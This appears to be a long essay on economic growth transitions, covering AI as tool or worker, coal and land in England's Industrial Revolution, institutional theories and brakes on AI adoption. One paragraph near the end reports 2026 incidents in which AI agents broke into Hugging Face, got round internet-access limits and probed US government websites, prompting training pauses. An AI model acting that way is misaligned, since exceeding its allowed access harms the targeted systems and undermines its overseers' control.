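Writers describe AI both as a tool and as a worker. Makrehchi places it in a series with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, each of which automated part of handling information. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, argues that AI is several things at once, including capital, infrastructure and "synthetic labor" that can replace people in mental work. Knowing how to use AI is also a skill that makes people more valuable.

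The same AI system can be a tool or a worker, depending on how people use it. A firm could test which it is by doubling the number of AI copies without hiring anyone. The AI is a tool if output barely changes because no one is free to use the extra copies, and a worker if output rises about as much as it would with more staff.

A translation agency might have AI write the drafts and a person check every sentence. If checking takes a fifth as long as translating, each translator can handle five times as much text. Another thousand copies of the AI would not increase output, because the translators are already busy checking. If customers accept unchecked translations, doubling the number of copies can double output, provided there is enough demand.

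By this test, a machine can be a worker at one task and a tool in the job as a whole. Machines have long done some tasks alone without setting off faster growth. Hanson's example in IEEE Spectrum is car making in the 1920s, when machines did much of the assembly. This raised the pay of designers and machinists because there were many more cars to design and build, while saddle makers and stable hands lost out. Hanson compares machines to a rising sea that covers the tasks they do best. So far the sea has covered only a little land at a time. If many jobs require similar abilities, however, they form a wide plateau, and a small further rise could cover nearly all of it. The economy's growth rate would then also depend on the tasks still left to people.

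He gives three reasons why growth would speed up after that:

- Firms would no longer have to wait for children to grow up and finish school. He thinks this alone could easily double or quadruple the growth rate.
- The cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so the cost of making workers would fall at that faster rate too.
- A growing economy would use more computers and spend more on improving them, so they would improve even faster than before.

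The last two reasons already applied to computers as tools. Computing got cheaper for decades, and the growing market for it funded further improvements, but this added little to total growth because computing was a small share of firms' spending. The same process would add far more if computers made up most of the workforce.

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI earns 2 percent of all income and that the amount of AI per hour of human work grows by 30 percent a year. By the growth accounting formula, AI then adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, about as much as all IT did after 2004. If it earned 40 percent of income and grew just as fast, it would add 12 points. Since most income goes to wages, AI could hardly earn 40 percent without doing much of what people are now paid to do.

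The reverse does not hold, because AI could do a lot of work and still generate little income. If competition made its work almost free, most income would go to the suppliers of inputs that were still scarce, and adding more AI would again do little for growth.

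## Release from scarce land and energy as the common cause

For most of history, land was the scarcest input. On one view, each past transition came when people found a way around that shortage. Farming produced far more food per acre, and coal later replaced wood, fodder and muscle, all of which needed land. This view would fill a gap in Hanson's case for machine intelligence. He argued that labour is the scarcest input today, but he didn't show that farming and industry had eased the main shortage of their own time.

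### What the land had to supply

The English historian E. A. Wrigley made the best-known case for coal. In an article for VoxEU, he points out that Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all dismissed the idea that growth could last, even as the Industrial Revolution was beginning. They had good reason, because a country could add workers and capital but not land, and land supplied almost all raw materials, including wool, leather and timber. Even iron required land, because ironmasters smelted the ore with charcoal made from wood. Producing Britain's mid-nineteenth-century iron output this way would have required covering the whole country with woodland.

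Wrigley restates this as a shortage of energy. Before coal, heat came from burning wood, and most motion came from people and animals, who got their energy from food. Nearly all energy therefore came from plants, which capture less than half a percent of the energy in sunlight. In *The Path to Sustained Growth*, he estimates that plants in England and Wales might have supplied as much energy each year as 56 million tons of coal, but adds that the real limit was much lower. By the 1850s, people there were burning about 56 million tons of coal a year.

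His figures for annual energy use in England and Wales, in petajoules, show how completely coal took over:

| Source | 1560s | 1700s | 1750s | 1800s | 1850s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and draught animals | 36 | 60 | 63 | 76 | 118 |
| Firewood | 21 | 22 | 23 | 19 | 2 |
| Wind and water | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 141 | 409 | 1,689 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 231 | 517 | 1,835 |

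Between the 1560s and the 1850s, England's population rose 5.5-fold, while energy from sources other than coal rose about 2.5-fold. By the 1850s, these older sources therefore supplied less than half as much energy per person as they had in the 1560s.

At first coal supplied only heat. It easily replaced wood where a vessel separated the fire from the product, as in salt-making or dyeing. In iron furnaces, impurities from the coal got into the metal, and ironmasters needed decades of trial and error to solve this problem. Motion still depended on muscle until engineers built a good steam engine. The engine turned heat into motion, so coal could replace fodder as well as firewood.

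Kenneth Pomeranz, a historian of China, uses coal to help explain why Europe industrialised when an equally well-placed China did not. As Clark and Jacks summarise his argument in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, British coal lay close to where people lived, whereas Chinese coal was far away in the north-west. He also gives weight to Europe's colonies, which supplied crops that Europe did not have the land to grow.

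Farming eased the shortage of land in a different way. According to Yudkowsky, it let some areas support a hundred times as many people. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, and Hanson counts seven and a half doublings in the farming era. So the slow spread of farming across suitable land could explain much of that era's growth, even if farmers never improved their methods, though it would explain less if few areas reached such densities. But once farmers had filled the land, they were as short of it as the hunters had been. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on AI and the Industrial Revolution, notes that farming raised productivity about as much as industry did, but did not make land any less important.

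### How much a fixed supply of land slows growth

In the production function Y = A · F(K, L)^α · W^(1−α), the exponent on land is 1−α. Call it s, for land's share, since in a competitive economy it is also the share of income that goes to landowners. If capital grows as fast as the population, then

growth of output per person = growth of technology − s × growth of population

As the population grows, each person has less land to work with, and s measures how much this lowers living standards. Suppose that s is 0.4, technology improves by 0.4 percent a year and the population grows by 1 percent a year. Living standards then grow by 0.4 − 0.4 × 1 = 0 percent a year. If s is 0.05 instead, they grow by 0.35 percent a year.

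Growth in total output rises much less, from 1 percent a year to 1.35 percent. Needing less land only removes a limit on growth, so it can't by itself raise growth from the farming era's rate to the industrial era's. That also requires better technology, more capital or more people.

The formula also shows how fast the population must grow to use up the gains from technology. With s at 0.4, an achievable 1 percent a year is enough. With s at 0.05, it would take 8 percent, far faster than people can multiply. Once land matters that little, better technology makes people richer even if they have as many children as they can.

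The Black Death gives some direct evidence that scarce land held back economic growth. It killed about a third of England's people and left the land as it was. According to *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998), wages were more than 50 percent above normal between 1410 and 1510, when the population was still about a third below trend. Wages fell back as the population recovered.

### Switching to a technology that needs no land

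Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott wanted a single model that covers both the centuries of stagnant living standards and the growth that followed. In their model people can make the same product in two ways, on a farm or in a factory:

farm: Y = A₁ · K^0.1 · L^0.6 · W^0.3

factory: Y = A₂ · K^0.4 · L^0.6

Only the farm needs land. The switch from one to the other happens as follows.

1. At first, factory technology (A₂) is so poor that a factory would lose money at the going wage, so everyone farms.
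2. Farm technology improves by about 0.09 percent a year. The population grows by 0.3 percent a year, which is just enough to cancel the gain, since 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09. Wages therefore stay flat.
3. Factory technology improves too, although nobody uses it yet. Because wages aren't rising, a factory can eventually afford to pay them.
4. Workers and capital then move to factories. Three generations later, farms employ less than 1 percent of either, and output per person is on its way to growing by 2 percent a year.

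In this model, growth accelerates even though neither technology starts improving faster. One of them had been improving quickly all along, but it affected growth only once it was good enough to use. Hansen and Prescott conclude that the transition was inevitable as long as technology kept improving steadily and nothing stopped people from adopting factories.

The model assumes, though, that factory technology improves by about 1.2 percent a year, thirteen times as fast as farm technology, even during the centuries before anyone builds a factory. Hansen and Prescott chose that rate to match growth after the Second World War. Their model can therefore explain when fast growth begins, but it assumes the fast growth itself and doesn't explain where the better technology came from.

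The scarce-land explanation predicts that land will lose value relative to output as factories take over. American farmland did, falling from 88 percent of a year's GDP in 1870 to 9 percent in 1990.

### What land rents reveal about England's growth

In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021, revised 2024), Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson tried to measure how much of England's growth between 1250 and 1870 came from needing less land.

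Bouscasse and colleagues use wages and population to estimate when productivity growth began in England. For three centuries the two moved in opposite directions, as they should if land is fixed and technology isn't improving. Wages rose when plague cut the population, then fell as the population recovered. In 1630 both were almost exactly what they had been in 1300. Soon afterwards they began to rise together, which can happen only if productivity is growing. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before about 1600 and about 2 percent a decade from then until 1800.

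For the years after 1760, Bouscasse and colleagues add data on capital and land rents. If land's share of income had stayed the same, total rent would have risen in line with the total wage bill. The wage bill grew greatly, because England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860 and wages rose as well. Rents increased only modestly, so the researchers infer that land had become much less important to production. They estimate that a 1 percent increase in land would have raised output by 0.54 percent before the Industrial Revolution, but by only 0.29 percent in 1860.

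During the Industrial Revolution, most of what had looked like faster productivity growth was the economy needing less land. To match the data after 1800, productivity has to grow by 16 percent a decade if land's importance is held fixed, but by only 5 percent if land's importance is allowed to fall.

They also calculate how rich people would eventually become if productivity grew by 6 percent a decade and the population went on responding to wages as it had before. With land as important as it was before industry, wages would end up four times as high as with no productivity growth. With its importance in 1860, they would end up nineteen times as high. (These two figures come from a version of the model that allows for changes in how many days people worked.)

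Their evidence that coal was responsible is indirect, because coal doesn't appear in their equations. Anything that held rents down, including food imports from countries with spare land, would look like a fall in the importance of land. They mention one such cause besides steam power, the shrinking role of food production in the economy. Coal use grew rapidly at the same time, so coal is a very plausible main cause, but their method can't separate its effect from those of the other causes.

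### How much coal was worth

Gregory Clark and David Jacks doubt that coal mattered so much. They estimate that coal mining became only about 10 percent more productive between the 1760s and the 1860s. Since mining was 1.6 percent of the economy, this added about 0.002 percent a year to national productivity growth. Cotton textiles added about 0.2 percent a year, and energy was a small part of the cost of making cloth. Critics of the coal theory often argue more generally that many industries accelerated without relying on fossil fuels.

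The cotton figures are a serious problem for the view that coal set off the Industrial Revolution. The mining figures are less of a problem, because they measure how much better miners became at digging. Coal could have freed a lot of land even if miners had not improved, as long as they could produce much more of it without the cost rising steeply.

Clark and Jacks themselves provide good evidence that Britain could get more coal by putting in more workers and machines, something it couldn't do with land. Landowners in north-east England charged mining companies only about a tenth of the price of coal at the pit for the right to dig it. If landowners had expected costs to climb as mines went deeper, they would have kept their coal in the ground until prices rose. Clark and Jacks simulate that case and get rents about ten times as high as the real ones of the 1740s. A group of coal producers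 known as the Grand Allies even paid £300 a year to keep one colliery shut for 42 years, which would have been pointless if its owners had wanted to save the coal for later.

Clark and Jacks also ask what would have happened if Europe had had no coal. English households burned 22 million tons of it a year in the 1860s. Growing enough firewood to replace this would have taken 25 million acres, and England had 26 million acres of farmland, but the forests around the Baltic and in Canada could have supplied the wood. Fuel would have cost households about twice as much, a loss of at most 2 percent of national income. Industry's use would have added at least another 4 percent to that loss if it had kept using as much energy. They admit that such calculations become less reliable the further they move from what actually happened.

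One country can import wood grown on other countries' land while its neighbours still farm, but the world as a whole has no outside land to use. The calculation is therefore a good reason to doubt that England needed its own coal by 1860, but a weaker reason to doubt that a growing world economy needed coal from somewhere.

### Growth that came before steam

The land theory explains the timing less well. Productivity in England began to grow around 1600, long before steam engines were widely used. World growth also picked up between 1500 and 1800, when coal was still unimportant almost everywhere outside Britain.

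Garfinkel conceded this when readers of his study pressed him on it. He replied that coal is usually described as part of a tipping point, in which an earlier boom based on trade brought England to the stage where it could stop relying on plants for energy. In the economic historian Robert Allen's theory, for example, growth in the seventeenth century gave England high wages and a large coal industry, which made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour and burned coal. One critic answered that if growth had already sped up before the tipping point, a forecaster most needs to understand what sped it up, which is a strong objection to treating coal as the trigger.

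Wrigley can accept this, because he is mainly explaining why the Industrial Revolution didn't stop, as everyone had reason to expect it would. He complains that historians have written much more about how it began. Earlier long booms, in ancient Rome, Song China and the Dutch Republic, had ended. Bouscasse and colleagues find that wages and population adjusted so slowly in England that even modest productivity growth could have kept wages high for centuries, but wages would still have sunk back once that growth stopped. The English boom could go so much further because it needed less land.

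Coal overtook firewood in England in the early seventeenth century, long before industry took off, according to Soft Machines' *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels*. Coal consumption per person then roughly doubled every fifty years, with no obvious jump during industrialization. Even such steady growth can cause an acceleration. If coal had grown at its average rate of 1.9 percent a year from the 1560s to the 1850s, and all other energy at its average of 0.3 percent, growth in total energy would still have risen from 0.5 percent a year to 1.8, because coal went from a tenth of the total to nine-tenths. Hanson's first formula, which adds several steady growth curves, produces accelerations in the same way.

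This would make the change gradual, and Wrigley's *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* describes the pace before 1850 as "more often measured than hectic".

The land theory complements the knowledge theory. People had mined English coal since the Middle Ages, but having it was not enough. They also had to learn how to build chimneys that carried off the smoke, smelt iron with coke and make an efficient steam engine. Bouscasse and colleagues say that the fall in land's importance counts as productivity growth in a simple model and as structural change in a more detailed one. A theory of knowledge can explain why people invented the steam engine, while the shortage of land explains why it did more for growth than a printing press or a better clock.

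### Labour in the place of land

*Explosive growth from substitution* applies this idea to AI. Land was the fixed factor that limited economic growth until steam let people use something else. Labour is now the nearest thing to a fixed factor, and AI might let firms replace it with machines they can build in any number. The essay compares 1600 to 1800, when towns and early industry grew but land still limited them, with 1970 to 2022, when the software industry grew but still needed people.

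The land arithmetic shows why this could matter more than the escape from land did. With s at 0.05 and technology improving by 0.4 percent a year, output per person rises because the population can't grow by 8 percent a year. Firms might well be able to add AI workers that fast. If AI did all the work, and the number of AI workers and the stock of other capital both grew by 8 percent a year, total output would also grow by 8 percent, with technology still improving by 0.4 percent a year.

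Growth rose greatly after the escape from land, but it stayed far below the 30 percent a year that counts as explosive in discussions of AI. On figures that Hansen and Prescott reproduce, British output per hour rose by about 1 percent a year between 1780 and 1870, and the population by slightly more, so total output grew by a little over 2 percent a year. This precedent shows that replacing a scarce input can speed up growth. It can't show by how much, because that depends on how fast the replacement can multiply and on what becomes scarce next.

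AI also shows little sign so far of making labour less important. In England, the evidence that land was becoming less important was that rents stayed low while everything else grew. The equivalent today would be a fall in workers' share of income, which by the essay's own account hasn't declined much in the 2020s. It could still fall later, since the importance of land took a century to halve.

Labour may be harder to replace than land was. Coal only had to supply heat and motion, which are the same whether they come from coal, firewood or a horse. But it never replaced land in growing food, and land still had more than half its old importance in 1860. People do many kinds of jobs, and demand for some of them, such as health care, grows especially fast as incomes rise. If AI replaced people everywhere except in those jobs, those jobs could come to make up most of the economy and slow growth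 in the rest.

On the other hand, AI workers could also do research, which coal never could, so the parallel may understate their effect.

The essay suggests tracking how large a part of the economy AI services become and how much human labour goes into providing them. Measuring the labour means adding up the work of everyone in the supply chain, from chip designers to the builders of data centres and power stations. According to the essay, nobody has seriously tried to do this. It would be well worth doing. If AI services grew to half the economy but needed as much labour per dollar as everything else, the economy would still depend on the number of workers, whereas half of it would no longer do so if those services needed hardly any labour.

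The parallel between AI and past accelerations holds only for industry, because farming made land more productive but left people dependent on it. AI that made workers more productive without replacing them would be closer to farming.

### What would run short next

Replacing one scarce input makes others scarce. An economy run by AI would still need energy, materials and sites to build on, so s in the land arithmetic now stands for these inputs. If s stays at 0.05, the economy can grow a great deal before they limit it much. Each doubling of machines and AI workers lowers output per machine by about 3 percent, so after ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, each machine still produces 71 percent as much as at the start. If s were 0.54, as in England before industrialization, each would produce less than 3 percent of its initial output.

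But s is unlikely to stay at 0.05 if nothing can easily replace energy or metals. When the elasticity of substitution is below one, an input takes a growing share of income as it gets scarcer. A small share today is therefore weak evidence that resources will never limit growth, just as the low cost of coal in 1860 is weak evidence that England could have managed without it.

Energy would probably be among the first problems. England and Wales took about 290 years to increase their energy use 28-fold. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would have to do so in 13 years, unless it produced more with each unit of energy. The supply need not be the obstacle. An acre of solar panels yields far more energy than an acre of woodland, because ordinary panels capture about a fifth of the sunlight that reaches them, while plants capture less than half a percent. But the panels, power lines and power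 stations still take time to build.

Some scarcities would only slow growth for a while, but others could stop it. People can build more electricity grids, chip factories and mines, although each may take years. *Explosive growth from substitution* predicts that delays like these will make the effect of AI gradual, even if AI research moves very fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts that research will accelerate less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Rich ore deposits and good sites with plenty of cooling water are more like land, because nobody can make more of them, though better technology may let people use poorer ones.

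Rents can help distinguish a fixed factor from one that others can build. Owners of a factor that can be built earn high profits only until others build more of it, whereas owners of a fixed factor can keep charging more as demand grows. English coal owners received about a tenth of the pithead price because there was always more coal to dig. Clark and Jacks point out that some Middle Eastern oil can be extracted for less than a tenth of its market price, and most of the rest goes to the owner. If AI began to replace labour on a large scale, lasting high rents on power sites or mineral deposits would be an early sign of the next limit to growth.

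## Institutions and culture as conditions for faster growth

England had coal and skilled craftsmen for centuries before it industrialised, so many historians look for a change in its institutions (the rules people live under and the bodies that enforce them, such as courts, parliaments and guilds) or in its culture (what people believe and admire). *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) describes a line of research that treats investment and innovation as only the immediate causes of growth, and geography, institutions and culture as the deeper ones. If that is right, even very capable AI might do little for growth until laws, firms and attitudes change.

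### Cause, condition and brake

An institution can cause a growth transition, be a necessary condition for one, or act as a brake on it. For example, a law might let a town's weavers forbid machine looms. If mill owners have looms ready and are waiting only for repeal, repeal causes the growth that follows. If nobody has invented the machine loom yet, repeal changes nothing at first, but it is a necessary condition because mills could never open without it. If the weavers can only delay each new mill in court for three years, the law is a brake.

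If an institution causes faster growth, growth should rise soon after it appears, and places that had it for a long time without accelerating are evidence against the claim. The claim that an institution is a condition for faster growth is much harder to refute, because only an acceleration without the institution would refute it. Historians who lose the argument that something caused the Industrial Revolution can therefore often still argue that it was a condition.

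The weavers resemble an example in Palladium's *Institutional Reforms Built the British Empire* (2022), which draws on the economist Mancur Olson. A guild with a local monopoly on weaving woollen cloth could suppress machinery in favour of hand work, and so keep output low. Olson argued that secure property rights can hold back growth if the property is a privilege of this kind.

### Kings who could not promise to repay

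The best-known institutional account concerns whether rulers can be held to their promises. Suppose a workshop earns 10 percent a year, but its owner thinks there is a 5 percent chance each year that the king will seize it. The expected return falls to 4.5 percent, and the owner may bury his silver rather than invest it. The king would gain from promising to leave workshops alone, but nobody can make him keep his word.

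North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that England solved the problem of rulers breaking their agreements in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when William of Orange and his English allies drove out James II. Earlier Stuart kings had obtained most of their loans by threatening lenders. The Crown borrowed £111,891 for one year in 1604–05, and in December 1609 it still owed nearly a fifth of the money. A king had some reason to repay so that he could borrow again, but this mattered little to him if he might lose his throne in a war. After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and Parliament represented people with wealth to lose.

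Lenders responded quickly. The founders of the Bank of England feared that its first loan to the government might not attract enough money, but investors took up a third of it on the first day. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, around 40 percent of national income. The interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in 1731. Since the government was borrowing far more at a much lower rate, lenders must have come to trust it.

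The link to industry is weaker. North and Weingast think the same commitment protected private property, and they show that trade in short-dated securities grew from £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million by the early 1710s. But they concede that data on the wider economy are too sparse for a proper test. The new debt also mostly paid for war with France. Pincus and Robinson, in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, quote Robert Allen's complaint that it was "a long stretch from the excise tax on beer" to James Watt's improved steam engine.

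Gregory Clark looked for the effect directly. If property had become safer, investors should have accepted lower returns on it, but he found that returns on English farmland stayed stable through both the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution. Koyama (2026) reports in *Political and Institutional Development in England* that rents in the Dutch province of Zeeland did fluctuate in wartime, so land markets can respond to danger. Clark concluded that English property had been safe since at least 1600. Stephen Quinn went further and argued that government borrowing after 1688 pushed up interest rates for private borrowers.

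The timing also counts against the Glorious Revolution as a cause of faster growth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth in England began around 1600, almost ninety years before the revolution, and that it stayed slow for more than a century after it.

Later defenders have changed the argument. Pincus and Robinson still consider 1688 a turning point, but they find few new rules in the settlement that followed. Parliament had abolished the most feared royal courts in 1641, and it had supervised royal spending at times since the 1620s. But after 1688 it became better able to enforce the rules. From 1689 it met every year, and an average session passed more than twice as many laws as before. The two parties hated each other, so government did not become more predictable, contrary to what North and Weingast had claimed.

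Geoffrey Hodgson argues in *1688 and All That* that property had been fairly secure since the thirteenth century and the problem was its feudal form. Many families held land under settlements that stopped the owner from selling it, so he couldn't easily borrow against an estate to pay for a canal. Financial reforms after 1688 put pressure on Parliament to loosen these rules. Koyama thinks the 1688 revolution mattered mainly because it produced a stable coalition of powerful people who broadly agreed about religion, foreign policy and the Crown, and so stopped fighting one another.

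The evidence for a change around 1688 is mixed. Cox (2012) reports that some researchers find sharp changes in access to credit and in the adjustment of property rights, while others find no break in many other data series. These findings are compatible with 1688 removing an obstacle to growth or supplying a condition for it, but they are poor evidence that secure property rights set off the Industrial Revolution.

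### Who kept the profits of Atlantic trade

In *The Rise of Europe*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005) try to explain why rulers came under control in only some countries. They start from a difference in urbanization between 1500 and 1850. The share of people living in towns rose from 10.1 to 24.5 percent in the five countries that traded most across the Atlantic (Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain), but only from 11.4 to 17 percent in the rest of Western Europe.

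Profits from the Atlantic trade, including the slave trade, were too small to pay for this growth directly. Acemoglu and colleagues think the profits raised growth by changing politics. In Britain and the Netherlands, where rulers already faced some limits, much of the money went to merchants outside the royal circle, who used their new power to demand protection for their property. In Spain and Portugal, the Crown controlled the trade and kept most of the gains. Like Britain and the Netherlands, Venice and Genoa had no absolute rulers, but they lacked easy access to the Atlantic and gained nothing from the trade.

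Evidence from ports supports this account. Atlantic ports grew much faster than other European cities, but Mediterranean ports grew no faster than inland cities, so a harbour alone was no advantage. The Atlantic countries' average score for how tightly institutions constrained rulers, on a scale from one to seven, rose from 1.75 in 1500 to 4 in 1800, while the rest of Western Europe stayed near 2.

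But the political half of the theory rests on a comparison of five countries, and Spain may not fit. Koyama cites research that finds no clear institutional gap between Spain and England until the mid-seventeenth century, which fits poorly with the theory's claim that differences dating from before 1500 decided who would benefit. The growth that the theory addresses was also slow. Output per person in the Atlantic countries rose about 1.8-fold between 1500 and 1820, or 0.2 percent a year, based on figures that Acemoglu and colleagues call educated guesses. So even if the theory is right, it explains how Britain became ready for industry but not why growth then accelerated.

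### Attitudes to invention and trade

Joel Mokyr, who also stresses the growth of knowledge about why techniques work, thinks culture changed first. In his account, educated Europeans came to believe they should study nature to make life better. Europe's division into rival states helped, because a thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to another state.

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey argues in *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010) that the decisive change was in attitudes to commerce. In her account, people in the Netherlands and then in Britain stopped looking down on merchants and inventors, which freed many more people to try new things. Like Clark, she argues, against North and Weingast, that English property was secure long before 1688.

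Cultural accounts can explain why so many unrelated things improved around the same time. Jason Crawford (2022), a writer on the history of progress, mentions better roads and canals, the engineer John Smeaton's experiments with water wheels, and cleaner city water. These came before railways, steam power and vaccines transformed the same fields. He infers that progress had some deep cause and did not simply follow from one invention or resource. His examples also suggest a slow transition, in which small improvements accumulated for generations before the famous inventions arrived.

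But culture is hard to measure, and it is easy to find admirable attitudes in a country that later got rich. *Culture and the Great Escape*, a survey of this research, reports that repeated empirical challenges have led some scholars to abandon cultural explanations entirely. Comin and colleagues, for example, trace Europe's lead to technological advantages it had thousands of years ago, in which case eighteenth-century attitudes would explain much less of it. The most useful evidence for McCloskey's or Mokyr's view would be a measure of attitudes that rises before incomes do in several places and predicts which of them will grow.

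### Expensive workers and cheap coal

Allen argues that labour-saving machines became profitable first in Britain because wages there were high enough and coal was cheap enough. His explanation does not require any change in laws or attitudes.

In an example with invented prices, a machine costs £15 a year, burns ten tons of coal a year and replaces one worker. In Britain a worker costs £30 a year and coal costs 50p a ton, so the machine costs £20 in all and saves £10 a year. In a country where a worker costs £15 and coal £1.50 a ton, the machine costs £30 and loses £15 a year, so nobody there has a reason to spend years inventing it. Later, British engineers improve the machine so that it costs £5 a year and needs only three tons of coal, and it becomes profitable in the second country too. This explains why industry began in Britain and why it then spread.

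Critics have mostly disputed the claim that wages were high. Judy Stephenson found that London builders took home less than the usual figures suggest, because contractors kept part of what customers paid. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that hand spinners, the workers replaced by some of the first cotton machines, were badly paid. If they were, saving on wages was a weak motive for mechanizing cotton, the industry that grew fastest. High wages also do little to explain Crawford's cleaner water.

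### Two booms that faded

A good account of the Industrial Revolution should also explain why earlier booms did not lead to one. China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) had printed books, paper money, large cities and an iron industry that burned coal. The Dutch Republic was the richest country in seventeenth-century Europe. The table lists what each place seems to have lacked, according to each account.

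| Account | Song China | Dutch Republic |
|---|---|---|
| North and Weingast: secure property and credit | A parliament that could hold the emperor to his promises | Nothing obvious |
| Acemoglu and colleagues: Atlantic trade with limited rulers | Atlantic trade, and merchants with power over the state | Nothing, since they count it as a success |
| Mokyr: a culture of useful knowledge | Regular contact between scholars and craftsmen | Enough innovation to take over from trade |
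| McCloskey: respect for commerce | High official standing for merchants | Nothing obvious |
| Allen: high wages and cheap coal | Probably high wages | Cheap coal |

Song China differed from eighteenth-century Britain in so many ways that every account of industrialization can find something it lacked. The Dutch are a harder test for these accounts. Around 1688, Holland was borrowing £5 million long term at 4 percent, while the English Crown paid between 6 and 30 percent for small, short loans. The Dutch had a government that lenders trusted, powerful merchants and a high regard for trade before the English did, so these conditions can't have been enough to cause industrialization, though they may have been necessary. Allen gives the most specific explanation for why the Dutch did not industrialize first, which is that they burned peat and had to import coal.

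Mokyr has a more general explanation for why booms faded. He argues that growth before the Industrial Revolution was "Smithian", after Adam Smith, meaning that it came from wider markets, specialisation and trade. Such growth slows once most of the profitable trades are taking place, and innovation was too rare and too narrow to replace it. This explanation of the slowdowns is convincing, but it doesn't show why innovation later became common.

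The historical record can't settle whether institutions and culture were conditions for faster growth, because industry arose independently only once. Isegoria's *The Industrial Revolution happened largely in one place* contrasts this with farming, which people developed separately in many places. With only one case, anything Britain had and other countries lacked fits equally well as an explanation.

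None of these accounts covers farming either. Early farmers may have needed some agreement about who could harvest a field, but they lived thousands of years before parliaments, public debt or the Atlantic trade. If farming and industry have a common cause, it isn't any of these institutions.

### If no single invention caused industry

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Tobias Baumann asked whether people were neglecting the chance that something other than AI would start a new growth mode. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *Ask Me Anything!*, agreed that they were. He found it "striking" that people expect a technological breakthrough in AI to cause the next transition, since very few commentators think such a breakthrough caused the Industrial Revolution. The leading theories are that it was caused by spare resources, better laws, high wages or culture. He suggested that a new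 system of government might be decisive next time.

Baumann strongly agreed. He thought modern economies still reward innovation badly, since an inventor can earn more from a convenient taxi app than from basic neuroscience. But he could not name a concrete reform that would speed up growth that much, and he saw no trend toward one.

MacAskill is right that a clever invention can fail to matter in the wrong society, but his argument has three weaknesses. First, some writers do put technology at the centre of the Industrial Revolution. One, quoted on Isegoria, calls it fundamentally a story about coal, steam engines and textile manufacture. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* suggests that if growth broke sharply from its earlier trend, specific developments such as new technologies probably caused the break. MacAskill's argument does fairly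 well by that test, since the group's own rough analysis puts the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend.

A more serious weakness is that two of the theories he lists, one about colonies and coal and the other about high wages, concern scarce inputs. An AI that could do most human work would relieve the shortage of labour, so it would be more like these causes than like a single ingenious machine.

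He also overlooks that the missing condition can differ from one period to the next. A forum user called nonn made a similar point in the thread. Someone who saw affordable engines, productive farms, lasting peace over a large area and a chance to profit from making things could reasonably have raised the odds of an industrial revolution within a century from a few percent to more than 20 percent. By then technology was enough to start one, because the institutions already existed.

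At the time, MacAskill thought there was a less than 10 percent chance that AI would make the world economy double in six months at some point in the next century. He now takes fast growth from AI much more seriously, and he co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

### Brakes on AI

Rich countries already have enforceable contracts, large capital markets and organised science, which are most of the conditions that historians name for industrialisation. Institutions are therefore more likely to slow AI than to speed it up.

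The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from turning them into useful products and from getting people to adopt those products. Methods can improve in months, but people and organisations change their habits slowly, and laws change even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest economic effects to take decades. If AI eventually doubled output, it would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth over ten years of adoption, but less than 2 over forty.

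Four brakes on industry have fairly close counterparts today:

- **Law and liability.** If an AI system misreads a scan, a court has to decide who pays. Until it does, a hospital may keep a radiologist to sign every report, and the AI remains a tool.
- **Reorganised firms.** Electric motors did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings, and an office that adds AI to its old procedures may gain equally little.
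- **Permission to build.** Data centres and power lines need land, grid connections and official approval, and neighbours can object to all three.
- **Public consent.** Guilds kept out machines that threatened their members. Licensed professions, unions and voters could do the same to AI.

North and Weingast's problem of broken promises could also return. Tritsaris notes that politicians have a reason to raise taxes on entrepreneurs once they have spent money they can't recover. A data centre is a good target because its owner can't move it, so a firm that fears such a tax may build less.

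Some obstacles only postpone growth, while others limit its rate. Suppose that AI needs electricity in proportion to its output, and that each doubling of the power supply takes five years to approve and build. If companies can apply for the next doubling only after finishing the last one, output can grow by at most about 15 percent a year. If they can apply well ahead, the five-year wait delays only the first doubling.

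In 2026 AI companies themselves slowed some of their training. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The pause followed a July test in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, to last until it was confident of better safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to an agent that had got round limits on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites.

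A two-week pause hardly matters for a growth transition. A year's delay would postpone the transition by a year without changing how fast the economy grew afterwards. An open-ended pause is more serious because its length depends on solving a safety problem. If each more capable generation of AI needed a longer pause than the last, the delays would slow progress. A pause at one company also has less effect if its competitors carry on.

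### Workers who need no persuading

AI could also weaken some of these obstacles. Firms are slow to adopt a new technology partly because managers and workers have to learn new routines. A firm that could hire AI workers that already knew the job would not need to retrain them. New firms with few human staff could avoid reorganisation and take customers from older ones. Allen's reasoning also supports this, since expensive workers and ever cheaper computing give firms a strong reason to replace workers with computers.

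This is a good reply to the argument that habits change slowly, but a weaker one on liability and permits. AI workers still need courts that will enforce their employers' contracts and power stations that nearby residents will accept. Replacing workers may also make public consent harder to win, because people who lose their jobs to AI have more reason to resist it than people who only have to learn a new tool.

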